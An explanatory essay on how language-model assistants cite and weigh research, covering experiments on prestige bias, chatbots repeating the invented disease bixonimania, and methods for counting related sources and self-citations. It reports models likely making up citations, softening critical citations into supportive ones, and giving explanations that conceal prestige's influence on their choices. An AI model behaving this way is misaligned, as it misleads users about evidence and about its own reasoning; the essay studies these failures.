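GPT-5 mini's preference followed the papers' content. It still chose nearly the same papers after other models had reworded all the titles and abstracts. The invented surnames explained about 5% of the variation in its choices, which is a small share, though it is odd that they had any effect. The model favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied papers. One of its least favoured papers was about detecting objects in 3D.

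This preference could help self-promoted methods, because developers tend to write the core papers on a new method, while outsiders are more likely to contribute applications. A model with the same preference in statistics would cite the papers that develop TMLE and omit many of the studies that applied it, even though those studies are better evidence of adoption. Extending the finding to statistics is a guess, though, because all 120 papers came from one area of computer science. The correlation between a paper's focus on core methods and its popularity with the models was also moderate, at 0.54.

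Alemohammad and colleagues also gave 53 of the tasks to eight human experts, whose combined choices were no more concentrated than chance would produce. This makes it harder to argue that the models had simply found the most relevant papers. But one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, and less concentrated choices aren't obviously better, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the papers the models favoured deserved their citations.

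### Fame, prestige and criticism

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, hid each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement with real references. The papers the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. The gap was widest in sentences that endorsed the cited work and much smaller in sentences that disagreed with it, where at least two models chose less-cited papers than the humans had.

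These ratios cover only the references that the researchers could match to a record in their database, which were 40% to 82% of the models' citations and 87% of the humans'. Some of the models' unmatched citations were probably made up. Models may cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, which would raise the ratios.

The models also criticised the work they cited less often. About 19% of human citations disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the authors' own, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. When the original sentence was critical, the model's replacement was critical only 35% to 51% of the time and supportive 13% to 31% of the time. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed this.

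An assistant can find the unfavourable papers on a method like harmony search. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that it could still cite Weyland's proof as background reading without conveying its point. However, their models were filling gaps in other people's conference papers on language processing. An assistant might do better when an engineer asks it directly what is wrong with a method.

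Among the citations that the researchers could trace through a network of co-authors, humans cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while models cited the same group only 0.5% to 1.6% of the time. The prompt gave the paper's title but no author names, so a model had little way of knowing whose collaborators to favour, and the lower rate does not show that models resist self-promotion. And when a user asks about a method, its developers' papers are relevant whoever the user is.

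Good papers often appear in prestigious journals, which makes it hard to tell whether a model chose a paper for its content or its prestige. To separate the two, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, wrote 250 computer-science questions, gave eight models ten papers for each, and asked them to pick the best one. They then swapped author details, venues and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged.

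When the papers' prestige was swapped, the recommendation changed 39.2% of the time, or 22% to 27% of the time for the three most advanced models. Those figures probably overstate the effect of prestige, because the models ran on default settings, where the same prompt can produce different answers. Only 40.9% of the changes went to a paper with more prestige. The overall distribution is better evidence, because random variation alone would have left the top group's share of recommendations about the same. That share was 52.1% when the papers had their own prestige and 32.5% after the swap.

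Jinadu and colleagues also tried inflating the prestige of middling papers. This changed fewer recommendations (21.7%), but 68.2% of the changes were to a paper with more prestige. Inflated credentials can therefore sway a model's choice, but on average the inflated papers won only slightly more often than chance would predict (27.1% compared with 25.6%).

In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence, followed by the authors' h-indices, which combine how many papers they have published with how often those papers are cited. A paper's own citation count mattered less, and the authors' institution hardly at all. Developers who cite themselves heavily can raise their h-indices and citation counts, so self-citation could influence an assistant's recommendations, but only if the assistant has those numbers. The pilot didn't include medicine's other signals of authority,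 such as clinical guidelines, which could easily outweigh an h-index.

Users can't rely on the assistant's explanation to reveal whether prestige influenced its recommendation. A strongly worded instruction to ignore prestige reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%, but it reduced mentions of prestige in the explanations much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%. A milder instruction may have backfired in the three most advanced models, where the share of changed recommendations rose by 3.9 points.

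### An invented disease

An experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, suggests that assistants may readily mention even an obscure method with few users, although the evidence so far points the other way. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spend too long in front of screens.

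According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. The first post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the preprints on 26 April and 6 May. Anyone who read the preprints could tell they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements mention the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers states that it is entirely made up.

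Chatbots were already describing the disease in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. The first preprint appeared only near the end of that month and the second came later, so the chatbots may have relied largely on the blog posts. The speed also suggests they used web search, since companies seldom train and release a new model within weeks. Osmanovic Thunström had wanted to show students how training data shapes a model's answers, but her experiment may have mostly tested retrieval.

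Chatbots' answers depended heavily on how people asked. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes giving chatbots only the symptoms. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they suggested other conditions and eventually bixonimania. She doesn't say how many conversations she had, so her account describes a tendency rather than a measured rate.

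Other researchers later cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal retracted in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but she does not compare their answers before and after it appeared. If she is right, a method's developers could benefit in the same way whenever an outsider cites their work without reading it closely.

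Newer models did not solve the problem straight away. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in spring 2026 ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then treated it as real a few days later. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at giving accurate medical information. After *Nature* published the story that April, several chatbots corrected their answers. When little text exists on a subject, a few critical articles may change a chatbot's answer as easily as a few favourable articles produced it.

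Real treatments differ from bixonimania in ways that could make a model either more or less likely to repeat an inflated standing. Multisystemic therapy has randomised trials and a sceptical review, so an assistant that searches for it will find some disagreement. But a real developer group's papers contain real data and none of the starship jokes found in the bixonimania papers, so a model has much less reason to doubt them.

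### Broad and narrow questions

The results are consistent with each other if models behave differently on broad and narrow questions. Thousands of texts discuss how to compare two groups, and a model asked about that gives the usual answer. When asked about an obscure method that perhaps five texts discuss, it repeats their claims. This explanation is an inference, because none of these researchers varied the breadth of the question while holding everything else constant.

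The bixonimania case supports this best, because the same chatbots that described the disease when asked about it by name ranked it low among possible causes when given only red eyelids as a symptom. But a question that names a disease also implies that the disease exists, and a model may repeat the user's assumption. This can't explain every case, since some chatbots supplied the name themselves when asked about eyelid colour and blue light. Blue light was a strong hint, though, because few genuine texts would have connected it with eyelids.

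Another possible explanation is web search. The chatbots that treated bixonimania as real could probably search the web, while many of the models that stuck to defaults relied on training or on papers in the prompt. If so, models would repeat thin sources whenever they search, however broad the question.

Evidence from advertising counts against the idea that language models repeat inflated standing. Some companies publish "best software" lists that put their own product first. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Lily Ray, 2026) reports that when Google's AI Overviews, which draw on web pages, cited such a list, they left the company that published it out of their recommendations 69% of the time. They usually recommended better-known rivals instead.

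Breadth can't be the whole explanation either. In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, every paper was equally visible and the models still favoured some over others, so a preference for defaults doesn't depend only on how much text exists. The effect of prestige also varied widely, even between widely studied topics. In the swap experiment, recommendations changed 15.7% of the time for questions about attention mechanisms, a basic component of language models, and 57.8% of the time for questions about summarising text.

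If the inference is roughly right, an assistant's two possible errors arise from different questions. When a researcher planning a small trial asks "which test should I use?", the assistant will probably name only Fisher's test, which risks false suppression. When the researcher asks how good the integer-programming test is, the assistant will probably rely on its developers' paper, which risks the opposite error. Researchers could test this by asking models both kinds of question about the same real methods.

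Popular self-promoted methods are a harder case. The grey wolf optimizer has thousands of citations, so a model biased toward familiar, highly cited work could be more likely to recommend it even in answer to a broad question. Magnitude-based inference could have a similar advantage on questions about small samples of athletes, because its developers and users wrote much of the advice on that subject in sports science. An answer about small samples in general would draw on the whole of statistics.

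## Counting sources by who wrote them

An assistant that searches for advice on small samples of athletes might find the 2009 guide and the 2018 advice article that recommend magnitude-based inference (MBI), along with three critiques. Will Hopkins and Alan Batterham contributed to both favourable documents, and the critiques also share authors. The assistant can start by comparing the names on the five documents to work out how many separate opinions they contain.

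### Linking related papers

The first step is to write down the exact claim and list the sources that support it. "MBI is popular" and "MBI makes fewer errors than a significance test" need separate lists, and a paper that just uses MBI belongs only on the first list. It helps to note what each source adds, such as new data, a new simulation, a proof or only a restatement. Medical papers need an extra check because one clinical trial can produce several of them. The trial's registration number usually shows which papers belong together.

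The next step is to match the authors' names. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019), a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes, matched authors by surname and initials. The 2018 preprint, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, argues that false matches are very unlikely because the researchers compared authors only within each claim. That is reasonable, since each claim had an average of 23.5 authors. An assistant that compared names across a whole field would mistake many more people for one another, so it should use ORCID numbers, which identify individual researchers, wherever papers give them.

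The assistant can then measure how much two papers' author lists overlap. Danchev and colleagues divide the number of shared authors by the number of different people on the two papers. Hopkins and Batterham wrote the 2018 article alone and the 2009 guide with two colleagues, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Sainani wrote her 2018 critique alone and is one of six authors of the 2020 review, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. Welsh and Knight's critique shares one author with the review, and the two papers have seven authors in total, which gives 1/7, or 0.14. The two critiques have no author in common, but each shares one with the review.

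This score can be misleadingly low for large teams. Two ten-author papers that share only the head of their laboratory would score 1/19, or about 0.05, even though that person may have designed both studies. Rieck, Mupepele and Dormann (2026), in *Authorship network bias in meta-analysis*, prefer to count the steps between papers. Papers that share an author are one step apart, and papers connected only through a third paper are two steps apart. By this method, all three critiques of MBI fall into one group.

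Shared data and software also connect papers. When several teams analyse the same dataset, *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) treats their estimates as perfectly correlated in principle. The teams show how much the choice of analysis matters but add no new information about the effect. A bug in a developer group's software could affect every paper that uses it, whoever wrote the paper. Sainani used the developers' simulation code in her critique, but this link matters less because she changed the code.

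### The effective number of sources

The effective number of sources is the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information as a given set of related ones. Suppose a developer group publishes k estimates of a treatment's effect. Their errors may be partly shared. In trials of multisystemic therapy, for example, the developers' close supervision could push every result in the same direction, while chance differences between the teenagers would affect each trial separately.

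Let r be the shared part's fraction of the total error variance, which is also the correlation between the errors of any two papers. If each estimate has an error variance of 1, averaging k of them shrinks the separate part but leaves the shared part as it was:

variance of the average = r + (1 − r)/k

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of 1/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

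n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For eight papers with r = 0.6, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65, so they count as 1/0.65, or about 1.5, independent papers. A ninth paper from the same group would add only about 0.01, while an equally good paper from an unconnected group would add 1. The group's total cannot exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here, however many papers it publishes.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, that every estimate has the same error variance and that every pair has the same correlation. Real papers rarely meet these assumptions, since a large trial gives a more precise estimate than a small one. A tutorial's recommendation isn't a numerical estimate, so the effective number is only a rough guide for such documents.

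Using the effective number only stops the assistant from becoming more confident with each new trial. It doesn't correct for bias. If the developers' supervision raises every result, their trials will overstate what an ordinary clinic can expect, whatever weight the assistant gives them.

### Choosing a value for r

Estimating r is hard because nobody can observe the errors directly. Rieck and colleagues instead check whether papers with closer authors have more similar results. For every pair of papers, they plot the similarity of the results against the number of steps between them. If the line is flat, authorship isn't making the results alike. If similarity falls as distance grows, they build the links into the statistical model that combines the studies.

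*Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* (2023) suggests a simpler check, comparing each research group's average result with everyone else's. Another option is to estimate both the effect and the correlation between studies that share authors. *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms* (2020) does this for a set of Italian studies, twelve of which have the same author.

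These checks need a reasonable number of papers from outside the group, which a new method doesn't have. An assistant would then have to borrow a value from other fields, where the values vary a lot. Danchev and colleagues found that pairs of papers with a common author disagreed about a drug's effect 1.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for pairs with no common author. If both kinds of pair were equally accurate and studied equally difficult claims, that would imply an r of about 0.9. But a lab that reuses the same cells and doses ought to get the same answer twice, so some of the extra agreement probably doesn't come from error.

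Rieck and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When they re-analysed nine published meta-analyses from psychology, biology, ecology and medicine, allowing for shared authors never changed a conclusion. But most of those literatures came from many small, unconnected groups. The correction should matter more when one group wrote most of the papers, as is usual with a method promoted mainly by its own developers.

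Evidence from finance falls in between. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers papers that reuse the same natural experiments, such as a change in the law that affected some firms and not others. Claims about heavily reused experiments were no less robust on average. But among claims about the same experiment, support for a claim was 3.8 percentage points lower for each one-unit rise in a count of its authors' papers on these experiments.

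Because there is so little evidence about r, the assistant should try several values. Eight papers count as 4.7 independent ones if r is 0.1, 2.6 if it is 0.3 and 1.1 if it is 0.9. If an answer would change within that range, the assistant should tell the user that it depends on a guess about r.

Some evidence supports this kind of discounting. Danchev and colleagues compared 2,493 claims, each supported by more than one paper, with the results of a large automated experiment. Widely supported claims were more likely to hold up, unless a few central authors had written most of the supporting papers. Claims that depended on a few authors in this way were predicted to do about as well as a claim from a single paper. Independent labs may choose to study effects that are easy to reproduce, so independence may not explain all of the difference.

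### Counting each group once

A simpler rule is to count each group once. This works for exact copies, but it discards information when each paper adds something new. Shao and colleagues measured how much is lost using an artificial problem in which two sources each issue three reports on a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source tend to be right or wrong together. The table shows the value of three agreeing reports from one source, and the chance that they are right if yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

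| Correlation within the source | Worth in independent reports | Formula's estimate | Chance the reports are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65% |

The formula gives slightly too high a figure at the two middle levels because these are yes-or-no reports, not measurements with normally distributed errors. Counting the source once gives 65% in every row, which is correct only in the last row.

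The rule they tested most closely keeps only each source's earliest report, which creates a second problem. If a source's first report is a yes and its next two are noes, the rule counts that source as a yes. Giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, is more accurate. At a correlation of 0.3, the majority vote's average squared error was less than a quarter of the earliest-report rule's, and it also did better than counting all six reports in full.

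The same problem arises with methods. An assistant that kept only a group's original paper would miss later reassessments, such as Dan Simon's reassessment of his own biogeography-based algorithm. If it gives each group one vote, it should read all the group's papers before deciding what that vote is.

Shao and colleagues then gave the six reports to four language models, told them how reliable and how dependent the reports were, and asked for a probability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. Telling them to count each source once led to a typical error of about 21 percentage points when the reports were independent, but made no difference when the reports were fully dependent.

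Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, so it had more to gain from the instruction than GPT-6 Luna, which stayed too close to the starting probability. The instruction cut Haiku's typical error from 18 points to 3 when the reports were fully dependent, but raised it from 12 to 21 when they were independent. Luna seldom followed the rule, but the instruction still reduced its error in the independent case from 28 points to 25.

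A milder note warning against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped little. A designer who doesn't know how much the sources depend on one another would do better to start with the milder note than with a strict count-once rule.

Real assistants also have less information than these models had. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, in an exploratory test, Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both models matched it in all 998 when they had the numbers. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since nobody can calculate the exact answer from a verbal description.

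### Recognising dependence but ignoring it

A language model may correctly identify two papers as related and still count them as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real medical papers. One case used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The researchers first showed the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then showed it a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE, and asked which was the independent one.

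OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 10 out of 10 attempts. In separate conversations, the researchers gave it the first STRIVE report and the later analysis and asked it to assess the combined evidence. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in 5 out of 5 attempts. The same thing happened with two other drug treatments. GPT-5.5 made the mistake only when the second paper contained something new. It handled exact repeats correctly every time, so it wasn't simply counting documents.

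Grouping the papers by trial helped GPT-5.5. Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its study and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 out of 5 attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in every attempt even after grouping. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose the cases themselves, so the results don't show how often an assistant would make this mistake in ordinary use.

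Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which reports conflicted. They measured separately whether a model could identify a relevant fact, such as which witness had been right more often, and whether that fact affected its decision. Many models identified the better witness nearly every time. But when the researchers swapped the witnesses' track records, GPT-6 Sol changed its choice to match every time, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice.

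The effect of independence varied as much. Zhang and colleagues compared reports from separate original records with reports from the same one. In one test, this difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. In a second test, where two speakers relied on either one record or two, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42.3 points. A model may therefore account for dependence in one setting but not in another. These tests had no correct answer, so a larger effect isn't necessarily better.

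When the researchers restated the relevant facts, the effect of swapping track records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Reorganising the same facts into a structured record made almost no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64.4 points. An assistant's designer should therefore give the model both the groups and a rule for using them.

With some models, it may be safer to remove repeated material before the model sees it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models three identical news reports of a false claim about an invented person. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of such claims, but none when the researchers added a note that the reports were reprints of one story. The smaller model phi4 accepted 90% without the note and 82% with it. In a simulated news feed, phi4 accepted far fewer false claims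 when software passed on only one report from each set of copies. Unlike reprints, papers from one group usually each add something, so an assistant should summarise related papers together instead of deleting all but one.

The same gap appears outside questions of authorship. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that in 93% to 100% of cases, models adopted answers to logic problems that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Asking an assistant whether two papers are related is therefore a poor test of whether its advice takes that relationship into account.

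### What author names miss

Grouping papers by author name can join papers that have little to do with each other, since two researchers may share a name. Rieck and colleagues consider a false link worse than a missed one because it can reduce the weight of a whole group, though a few false links had a negligible effect in their simulations. Large consortia are harder to deal with. If most of a field's researchers sign one set of guidelines, counting steps puts nearly all of their other papers within two steps of each other. The overlap score works better in this case, since two papers that share one author out of 300 score close to zero.

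Grouping by name can also miss real connections. If a former student learned a method from its inventor and now publishes alone, the student's papers share no author with the inventor's. Rieck and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure misses mentoring and supervision, and mention an earlier proposal to use researchers' lifetime records of collaboration. Using those records would identify most former students, but it would also link people who wrote one paper together twenty years ago and have disagreed ever since.

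Counting former students as part of the developer group can make a large difference. Suppose the group has written eight papers and its former students have written three more. If all eleven belong to one group with r = 0.6, they count as about 1.6 independent papers. If the students' papers are fully independent of the group and of each other, the total is about 4.5. The right figure is probably between these two, so an assistant could report both or give the former students' papers a lower r.

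Mistakes in grouping affect what a model concludes. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the documents' content the same and changed only how they were grouped. Wrongly splitting a group added 10 to 33 percentage points to its influence, and wrongly merging separate groups removed 9 to 32. Grouping too aggressively is therefore about as harmful as grouping too little, and it could lead a model to wrongly discount a method that several teams have tested.

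Counting sources by author fails most seriously when the authors are unconnected. Ten textbook writers might each recommend a test because they read the same simulation by the test's inventors. Comparing the writers' names wouldn't reveal this, and comparing their wording wouldn't help much. In experiments with AI agents, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that a filter for duplicate reports responded strongly to how the reports were written and barely to whether they came from the same evidence. Metales and colleagues checked reports for names of people and places that were missing from an earlier report. This check caught nearly all copies reworded by AI models, but only 17% of real news articles that shared a source with another article.

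Scientific papers are easier to trace than news because they usually cite their evidence. The assistant can follow each recommendation back through its references to the original data, simulation or proof. If ten textbooks all lead back to the inventors' simulation, the assistant has one test of the method's merit and ten writers who found it convincing. How much their judgement adds depends on whether they checked the simulation or only repeated its conclusion, so the assistant needs to read why each of them cited it.

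## Checking who cites the method and why

Google Scholar counts every citation of a paper equally. The grey wolf optimizer's thousands of citations include some from engineers who used it, some from its own developers and some from its critics, but the total doesn't show how many came from each group. An assistant that has already grouped papers by author can separate the developers' citations from everyone else's, then read a sample of the outsiders' papers to see why they cited the method.

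### Splitting the count

Suppose a method's original paper has 500 citations. The assistant checks each citing paper's author list for the method's inventors, then for their regular co-authors and students. The inventors wrote 180 of the citing papers, and their co-authors and students wrote another 90 without them. The other 230 papers share no author with the developer group, so the independent citation share is 230/500, or 46%.

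Some databases can exclude self-citations. *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a paper with 12 authors and 102 citations. Of the citing papers, 24 have at least one of those 12 as an author, and excluding these leaves 78. This removes only citations by people who wrote the cited paper, so the assistant still needs a list of the rest of the developer group.

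Ioannidis (2014), in *A generalized view of self-citation*, distinguishes four types: direct, co-author, collaborative and coercive induced. In a direct self-citation, authors cite their own work. In a co-author self-citation, someone else who helped write the paper cites it later. A collaborative self-citation comes from a colleague who did not help write the paper, and a coercive induced one comes from an outsider who added it under pressure from a reviewer or editor. Matching names finds direct and co-author self-citations, and a good list of collaborators finds most collaborative ones, but coercive induced ones look like independent citations.

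### Use, passing mention and criticism

Reading all 230 independent papers would take a long time, so the assistant draws 100 at random. It finds that 20 use the method, 65 only mention it and 15 criticise it. If the sample is typical, about 46 of the 230 papers use the method, which is only 9% of the 500 citations. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between 30 and 60. A rival method with 120 citations, 60 of them from outsiders who used it, would probably be more widely adopted despite having less than a quarter as many citations.

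The assistant should count a paper as using the method if it applies the method to its authors' own data or design problem, but not if it runs the method only to compare it with the authors' new algorithm, because those authors are recommending something else. This distinction matters most in optimisation, where such comparisons are routine. A paper that tries the method and finds it worse than the alternative should be counted as criticism.

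An earlier study, described by Cascarina (2023) in *Self-referencing rates in biological disciplines*, sorted references more finely, into applied, contrastive, supportive, reviewed and perfunctory. The largest share of authors' references to their own papers, 32%, applied the earlier work. But about 23% were perfunctory, compared with about 14% of references to other people's papers. Developers' citations of their own work are therefore often useful to readers, but they don't show whether outsiders have adopted the method.

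Authors and publishers could save the assistant some of this reading by labelling each citation with its purpose. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a machine-readable vocabulary for these labels. Without them, a language model has to judge the purpose from the text around the citation. A person should check a few dozen of its decisions, especially about critical citations, because the models that Liu and colleagues tested often replaced these with neutral or supportive ones.

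### What counts as a high self-citation rate

Published self-citation rates can differ just because researchers define them differently. *Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals* gives the example of a three-author paper with 100 references. The first author helped write 5 of the cited papers, the last author helped write 10, and at least one of the three helped write 18. The paper's self-citation rate is therefore 5%, 10% or 18%, depending on whose papers are counted.

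Cascarina measured the share of each paper's references that cited an author's own work, using the highest rate of any single author, and found medians of 8–13% across journals in biology and medicine. Ioannidis and colleagues measured citations received, and found a median self-citation rate of 12.7% among the 100,000 top-ranked scientists in their database, with half of the scientists between 8.6% and 17.7%. The rate was lower for articles in three leading general medical journals, where Kulkarni, Aziz and colleagues (2011), in *Author Self-Citation in the General Medicine Literature*, found that about one citation in 15 came from an article's own authors.

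Self-citation rates also differ by field. In *Quantitative research assessment*, Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023) list the rates that only the top 5% or 1% of established, highly cited authors exceed. These rates include citations from any coauthor of the cited paper.

| Field | Rate exceeded by 5% of authors | Rate exceeded by 1% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and business | 16.6% | 24.2% |
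| Clinical medicine | 22.1% | 29.3% |
| Engineering | 34.3% | 48.1% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 37.7% | 56.0% |
| Physics and astronomy | 40.6% | 52.7% |

In the example of 500 citations, the inventors wrote 180 of the citing papers, or 36%. As a self-citation rate over a whole career, that would be high but within the usual range for a statistician, and extreme for a clinical researcher. The comparison is rough, because one paper's rate can differ a lot from its authors' career average.

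Pesquisa FAPESP's *The shadow of self-promotion* (2020) reports Ioannidis's advice to look more closely at anyone whose self-citation rate is above 25%. That threshold is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but using it as a verdict would be unfair to many physicists and too lenient on some economists. It would also count against young scientists, whose median rate can be three times that of very senior ones, as Ioannidis and Maniadis note.

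Little-cited work has a similar problem, because few outsiders have discovered it yet. Scientific American's *On Self-Citation* describes a study of Norwegian authors in which self-citations made up about 30% of citations to articles cited fewer than five times, but less than 20% for articles cited 46 to 50 times.

In a small field, a high self-citation rate may be almost unavoidable. Suppose 40 papers exist on a topic and the developer group wrote 30 of them, including the original. If every later paper cited the original, about three-quarters of its citations would come from the group, even though nobody had favoured their own work. A fairer measure compares the citations authors made with those they could have made.

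Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, examined citations among 36 articles on whether chlorinated pools give children asthma. Authors could have cited earlier articles 570 times and did so 191 times. They cited an earlier article 64% of the time when it shared an author with their own, but only 28% of the time when it didn't. Authors clearly favoured their own work, though some of it may also have been more relevant.

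### Citations that reviewers ask for

Journals usually ask other experts to review a paper before publishing it. If the paper is about a specialised method, the method's developers are natural choices. They may rightly point out that the paper misses an important article of theirs, but authors who want to be published may also find it hard to refuse a request to cite the developers' work.

For *A retrospective study investigating requests for self-citation during open peer review* (2020), Peebles, Scandlyn and Hesp read 932 reviews of papers published in *BMC Medicine*. A third of the 581 citations that reviewers requested were to the reviewer's own work. Authors added 65% of these and 52% of the others. Reviewers made their interest clear in only 14% of the reviews that asked for citations to their own work. *Potentially coercive self-citation by peer reviewers* (2015) found that reviewers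 gave no reason for 21% of requests to cite themselves and 5% of requests to cite others.

Agreeing to a reviewer's request for a citation may help a paper get through review. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (Barnett, 2025) examined more than 37,000 reviews from four journals that publish their reviews. In 441 cases, reviewers who weren't cited in the original paper mentioned their own work in the first review. They approved 92% of the revised papers that then cited them, but only 76% of those that didn't. Barnett hadn't planned this comparison, and authors who added the citation may also have been more willing to fix everything else, which would make approval more likely.

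These citations probably make up a small part of most totals. In the *BMC Medicine* study, authors added 127 citations to reviewers' own work across 373 papers, or about one for every three papers. They could matter more for a method with few experts, because its developers may review many of the papers about it.

### Warning signs in reference lists

Wren and Georgescu (2022), in *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers*, looked for traces of such pressure in the publication records of 20,803 active biomedical authors. Most papers that cite an outsider cite only one or two of that person's works, and higher numbers become rarer in a regular way. An author who often got others to add references would disturb this pattern. Wren and Georgescu propose five warning signs:

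- long or frequent runs of consecutive references to one outsider's work
- several papers that each cite the same outsider unusually often
- single papers with an extreme number of such references, such as 17 or more, which occurs about once in 3,942 citing papers
- a concentration of heavily citing papers in one journal
- a large share of the author's own reference lists going to the author's own work.

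They found that the Gini index alone captured much of the same information. Economists use it to measure income inequality, and here it measures how unevenly an author's outside citations are spread across the citing papers. If ten papers each cite three of the author's works, the index is 0. If nine papers cite one work each and the tenth cites 21, the total is still 30 but the index is 0.6.

Between 81 and 231 authors (0.4% to 1.1%) had an index too high to be part of the normal spread, depending on how strict the test was. Wren and Georgescu also estimate that about 16% of authors may have manipulated reference lists at some point. That estimate is much weaker, because it assumes that the index would be symmetrically distributed if nobody manipulated them. Authors who cited themselves in at least 18% of their references were more likely to have an unusual index.

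In one of the most extreme cases, 60 papers by other people cited at least 17 of one researcher's works, often after near-identical sentences on trivial points. A journal later found that this researcher had pressed authors for citations while serving as an editor. But Wren and Georgescu stress that an anomaly isn't proof. The same pattern can come from a long review, a tribute to a retired colleague, or a database that treats two spellings of a name as two people.

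If a paper cites ten of a developer group's articles after a sentence such as "other work has been done in this area", an assistant should treat the citations as a passing mention and count the citing paper once instead of ten times. The assistant doesn't need to decide why the block of references is there.

### How citations can build authority for a weak claim

Citations can make a claim look better supported than it is, even when nobody manipulates a reference list. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened with the claim that muscle fibres in patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, recorded the 675 citations between them, and classified each as supportive, neutral or critical.

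The claim began with a few experiments. The four most authoritative papers with experimental data all supported it and came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories. In them, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

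Of 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Two of the other six papers came from the same laboratory as those four, so a preference for one laboratory doesn't fully explain the difference.

Reviews then multiplied the effect. If a review cites four experiments and 50 later papers cite the review, 200 chains of citations lead back to the same four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 critical chains. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all the chains.

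Some authors also changed what the cited papers had said. One early paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but dropped the "may", stating that the deposits come before other damage. Another team had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three papers cited this result as confirmation.

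To test how much the neglect of critical papers mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited comparable critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, as measured by a formula like those search engines use to rank web pages. Selective citation was therefore enough to explain the imbalance. Greenberg didn't test whether the claim was true. Someone else might also have classified some of the citations differently, although a second investigator checked 17% of the text and citations.

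Researchers can cite selectively without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes talks on the genetics of language disorders in which she cited three twin studies with similar results. For a year or two she forgot to mention a fourth study with conflicting results, although she had worked with its authors.

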